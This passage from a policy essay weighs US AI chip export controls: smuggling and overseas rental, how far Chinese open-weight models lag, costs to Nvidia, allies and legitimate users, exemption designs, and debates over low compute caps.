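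Chinese companies also legally rented a great deal of computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, estimates this capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before the United States announced its rule on remote access. On November 23 the Commerce Department also added seven Southeast Asian entities to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers.

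Smuggling weakens the controls and leaves more of the burden on people who obey them. An AI company in Shanghai may decide that smuggled H100s are worth the risk, but a public university or a studio with American clients has more to lose if it is caught with them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

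Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was also Chinese. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between laboratories could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

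A lag in days also depends on when someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and its lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95. The shorter lag may mean that Chinese developers are catching up, but American progress has also sped up. If the leading models improve twice as fast, the same gap in ability amounts to half as many days.

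### Did the controls cause the lag?

Amazon, an American company, can buy all the chips it can afford, yet on December 3 its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi. A company can therefore fall months behind for reasons unrelated to export controls. The comparison doesn't show that the controls had no effect on Moonshot, though, because Amazon may have had other priorities, such as making its model cheap to run.

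Chinese companies may also be able to follow closely behind American ones without matching their hardware. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models, though analysts also pointed to more efficient methods. If copying explains much of the progress, a chip shortage may make it hard for China to take the lead but do little to stop it from following closely.

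The most direct evidence that hardware matters comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters for The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). They said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. If each new model still came out 64 days behind, Moonshot's average lag between releases would be:

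Release every six months: 64 + 182 ÷ 2 = 155 days

Release every year: 64 + 365 ÷ 2 ≈ 247 days

Losing all access would therefore add about three months to the average lag. This prediction comes from a company that would benefit from looser rules. The November rule also does not cut off all access, because Moonshot can still rent below the threshold or through a licensed supplier. Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

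The causes are also hard to separate for Z.AI, another Chinese developer. It missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could delay the model further, into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of the size and, the company says, performs as well as much larger models.

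The November rule allows a better test. Researchers could compare Chinese developers that relied on chips rented abroad with those that used chips at home, before and after the rule. If both groups face the same defences against distillation but only the developers that rented abroad fall further behind, the rule is a more likely cause than the defences.

How far the best Chinese model lags is also only a partial measure of the controls' benefit. Parrack argues that more computing power lets a country run more experiments at once and use more AI systems across its economy and armed forces. On that view, the controls could matter a great deal even if Chinese models no longer lagged.

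### Sales, rivals and allies

After the US government told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and commitments to suppliers. It said it also missed $2.5 billion of sales that quarter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted that the Chinese AI market would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. Huang was arguing for the right to sell there, and his figure was for the whole market, not Nvidia's lost sales. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can often find other buyers for the chips it can't sell in China.

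Lost sales could also leave less money for research, but Nvidia's research spending rose from $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion in the year to January 2025, while the controls were in force. Companies with weaker demand elsewhere may have suffered more. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2024 that US export controls had reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion, and found that the suppliers' profits and employment also fell. Their study covered controls on Chinese buyers in general, not only those on AI chips.

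Huang and others also argue that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares two policies. In the looser one, Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the American government enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws licences to sell the H200 to China. The table shows the projected ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030 under each policy.

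| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese production, the stricter policy gives the United States a bigger lead in both columns. But if the stricter policy is what makes Chinese production grow quickly, the lead in 2030 is five times under either policy, so the extra restrictions don't increase it. They would still widen the gap before then, since Rhodium Group expects the stricter policy to double it to twelve times in 2027. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, and its officials have discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that needed no US licence. This suggests that production would grow under either policy, but not how fast.

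The harm to relations with allies is even harder to quantify. The AI Diffusion Rule, which drew Swiss and Polish complaints, never took effect. Malaysia, Thailand and the other countries in the November rule now have to help police smuggling or risk penalties. American controls also depend on the cooperation of other governments, including the Netherlands, where the lithography company ASML is based.

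### The bill for everyone else

The November rule affected innocent customers almost immediately. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order. Banks reportedly put loans for related projects on hold. A Thai hospital that ordered a server in October could face the same delay as a company that planned to rent its servers to Chinese AI developers.

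Some users may gain from lower rental prices. Asian data centres have started looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, according to an index that The Business Times cited. A laboratory that rented eight B300s for a week would save about $700. The rule may not have caused the drop, because rental prices also change when new data centres open.

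The known losses to gamers and artists look small beside those of chip makers such as Nvidia, though that doesn't make them easier for a freelancer to bear. In November 2023 an RTX 4090 cost about 6,500 yuan more in China than at launch. If 100,000 people (a hypothetical number) paid that much extra, the total would be 650 million yuan, or about $90 million, and dealers would have received most of it. This estimate leaves out the loss when a chemist never starts a project or a small studio turns down a film.

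### Six ways to exempt legitimate users

A government can reduce the burden on legitimate users by exempting some hardware or some buyers. These exemptions differ in whom they spare and in how much officials have to know about the user.

| Basis of the exemption | Who is spared | Who is still caught | What someone must check | What gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product type, such as gaming cards | Gamers, freelance artists, studios with desktop cards | Render services and laboratories with server cards | How the manufacturer designs and markets the chip | Large clusters of gaming cards |
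| Chip performance, such as a TPP below 4,800 | Buyers of slower chips | Anyone who needs one fast chip | The data sheet | Many slower chips working together |
| Quantity, such as 1,700 H100s a year | Most studios, laboratories and small AI firms | National supercomputers and the largest studios | A buyer's purchases from all suppliers, and its owners | Orders split among front companies; harmful work that needs few chips |
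| End use, such as rendering or weather forecasting | Non-AI users of any size | Anyone who also trains small models | What the chips compute, for as long as they run | Chips can switch to AI within hours |
| Type of institution, such as universities | Academics, including AI researchers | Studios, small firms, independent researchers | Accreditation, and who else uses the machine | Universities that do military work or share chips with companies |
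| Headquarters, such as American-owned companies | Those companies' branches abroad | Local companies and universities | The ultimate parent | Exempt companies can rent chips to others |

Suppose a Malaysian-owned animation studio in Kuala Lumpur wants 20 RTX 5090s for its artists' desktops and four Nvidia L40 server cards for overnight rendering. Suppose also that a chemistry laboratory at the University of São Paulo wants a server with eight H100s. The laboratory will mostly use it to simulate proteins, but one student also plans to train a small language model.

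An exemption for gaming cards lets the studio buy the RTX 5090s but not the L40s. A limit on TPP alone lets it buy the L40s but not the RTX 5090s, because an L40 scores about 2,900 and an RTX 5090 about 6,700. The studio would need both to get everything it wants. Neither helps the laboratory, although its server has less computing power than the studio's 24 cards together.

The November rule's exemption depends on where a company is headquartered, so it helps neither of them, because both are locally owned. American companies qualify as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Favouring American companies makes sense if the government trusts them more or can punish them more easily.

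If the exemption depended on the type of institution, the laboratory could buy its server and let the student train the model, while the studio would get nothing. An exemption for rendering and simulation would cover all of the studio's work but not the laboratory's model training, so the laboratory would have to send the student elsewhere or persuade officials to ignore small models. Someone would also have to keep checking what the chips were being used for, and no detector can yet do this reliably for ordinary scientific work.

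An allowance based on quantity exempts both the studio and the laboratory. The studio's cards are equivalent to about nine H100s and the laboratory has eight, both far below the limit of 1,700. Officials would need to know only how many chips each organization buys and who owns the organization, not what it computes.

The main weakness of the allowance is that a large developer could set up front companies. It could collect 2,048 H100s, as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, through two buyers with allowances of 1,700 each. It would need 21 buyers if the allowance were 100 chips, and 128 if it were 16. A lower allowance makes evasion harder and still covers the studio and the laboratory, but at 100 chips a university could no longer buy a cluster like Princeton's without a licence. The allowance would also do little to stop smugglers, who do not declare their purchases.

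### The argument over very low caps

Scher and colleagues would accept a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities because they think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Extinction is permanent, while a studio can recover from a lost contract and a laboratory can repeat a simulation.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the risk. Suppose a strict cap costs the world $1 trillion a year, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million. Both values are invented. The cap is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by more than:

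$1 trillion ÷ (8 billion × $1 million) = 1 in 8,000

Someone who thinks the cap would reduce the risk by 1 in 100 will find the decision easy, even without counting future generations. Studios and university laboratories would bear only a small part of the trillion-dollar cost, so doubling their losses would hardly change the answer.

Critics can object that almost any restriction passes such a test if its supporters claim a large enough effect. The cap might also fail to reduce the risk. Researchers could keep improving algorithms on small machines, and a government that cheated could gain an advantage over those that complied. Enforcement could be dangerous if it led to a conflict between nuclear powers or let a few governments gain control of most computing. Limiting AI would also mean losing some of its benefits, such as new medicines.

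The studio, with about nine H100-equivalents, and the laboratory, with about eight, could operate under the cap at first. If the treaty's members later had to lower the cap to two because algorithms had improved, both would have to move their chips into a monitored facility or give some up. The objection that low caps hurt small users is therefore stronger for the later years than for the early ones.

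### Narrower rules

Sastry and colleagues also worry about catastrophic misuse, but want to exempt consumer hardware and other small-scale computing from the rules as far as possible. They warn that governing chips can invade privacy, expose trade secrets, damage the economy and concentrate power. They think governments should control hardware only when they have good evidence of a severe danger that they must prevent in advance, and should review the controls regularly.

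Others prefer rules on models or their uses. Hooker argued that the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to developers of the most powerful models without limiting what hardware anyone may buy. The studio would have no duties under that law, and the student's language model would be far too small to be covered. But a law on models works only where a government can find the developer and make it comply. California cannot inspect a secret training run abroad, and no government can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

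Companies on both sides of the argument over China have large interests at stake. Anthropic wants the United States not to make it easier for the Chinese government to catch up. According to Rhodium Group, the company also reasons that America can safely slow its own most advanced work only if China slows down too. Tighter controls would also help Anthropic's business, because it competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia would earn more from looser ones. These interests don't make either company's argument wrong, but they are good reasons to look for evidence from other sources.

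### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree largely about facts. Part of Anthropic's case would be wrong if strict controls led Chinese factories to produce many more AI chips by 2030, and part of Nvidia's would be wrong if Chinese production grew just as fast under loose controls. The size of the smuggling trade and the effect of the November rule on Moonshot are also factual questions, and evidence on both should improve in 2027.

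Sastry and Scher disagree about facts, including how soon a small cluster could produce something catastrophic, but they might reach different conclusions even if they agreed on every probability. One person may accept a 1 in 8,000 yearly chance of extinction in return for cheaper medicines and open research, while another may think that no government has the right to take that chance. Supporters of low caps also tend to want developers to prove that large training runs are safe, while supporters of narrow rules tend to want governments to prove that small users are dangerous.

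People also disagree about whose burdens should count. An American official may give little weight to how the limits affect a laboratory in São Paulo, because Brazilians do not vote in American elections. The negotiators of a worldwide treaty could not ignore those effects so easily, because they would need Brazil to sign.
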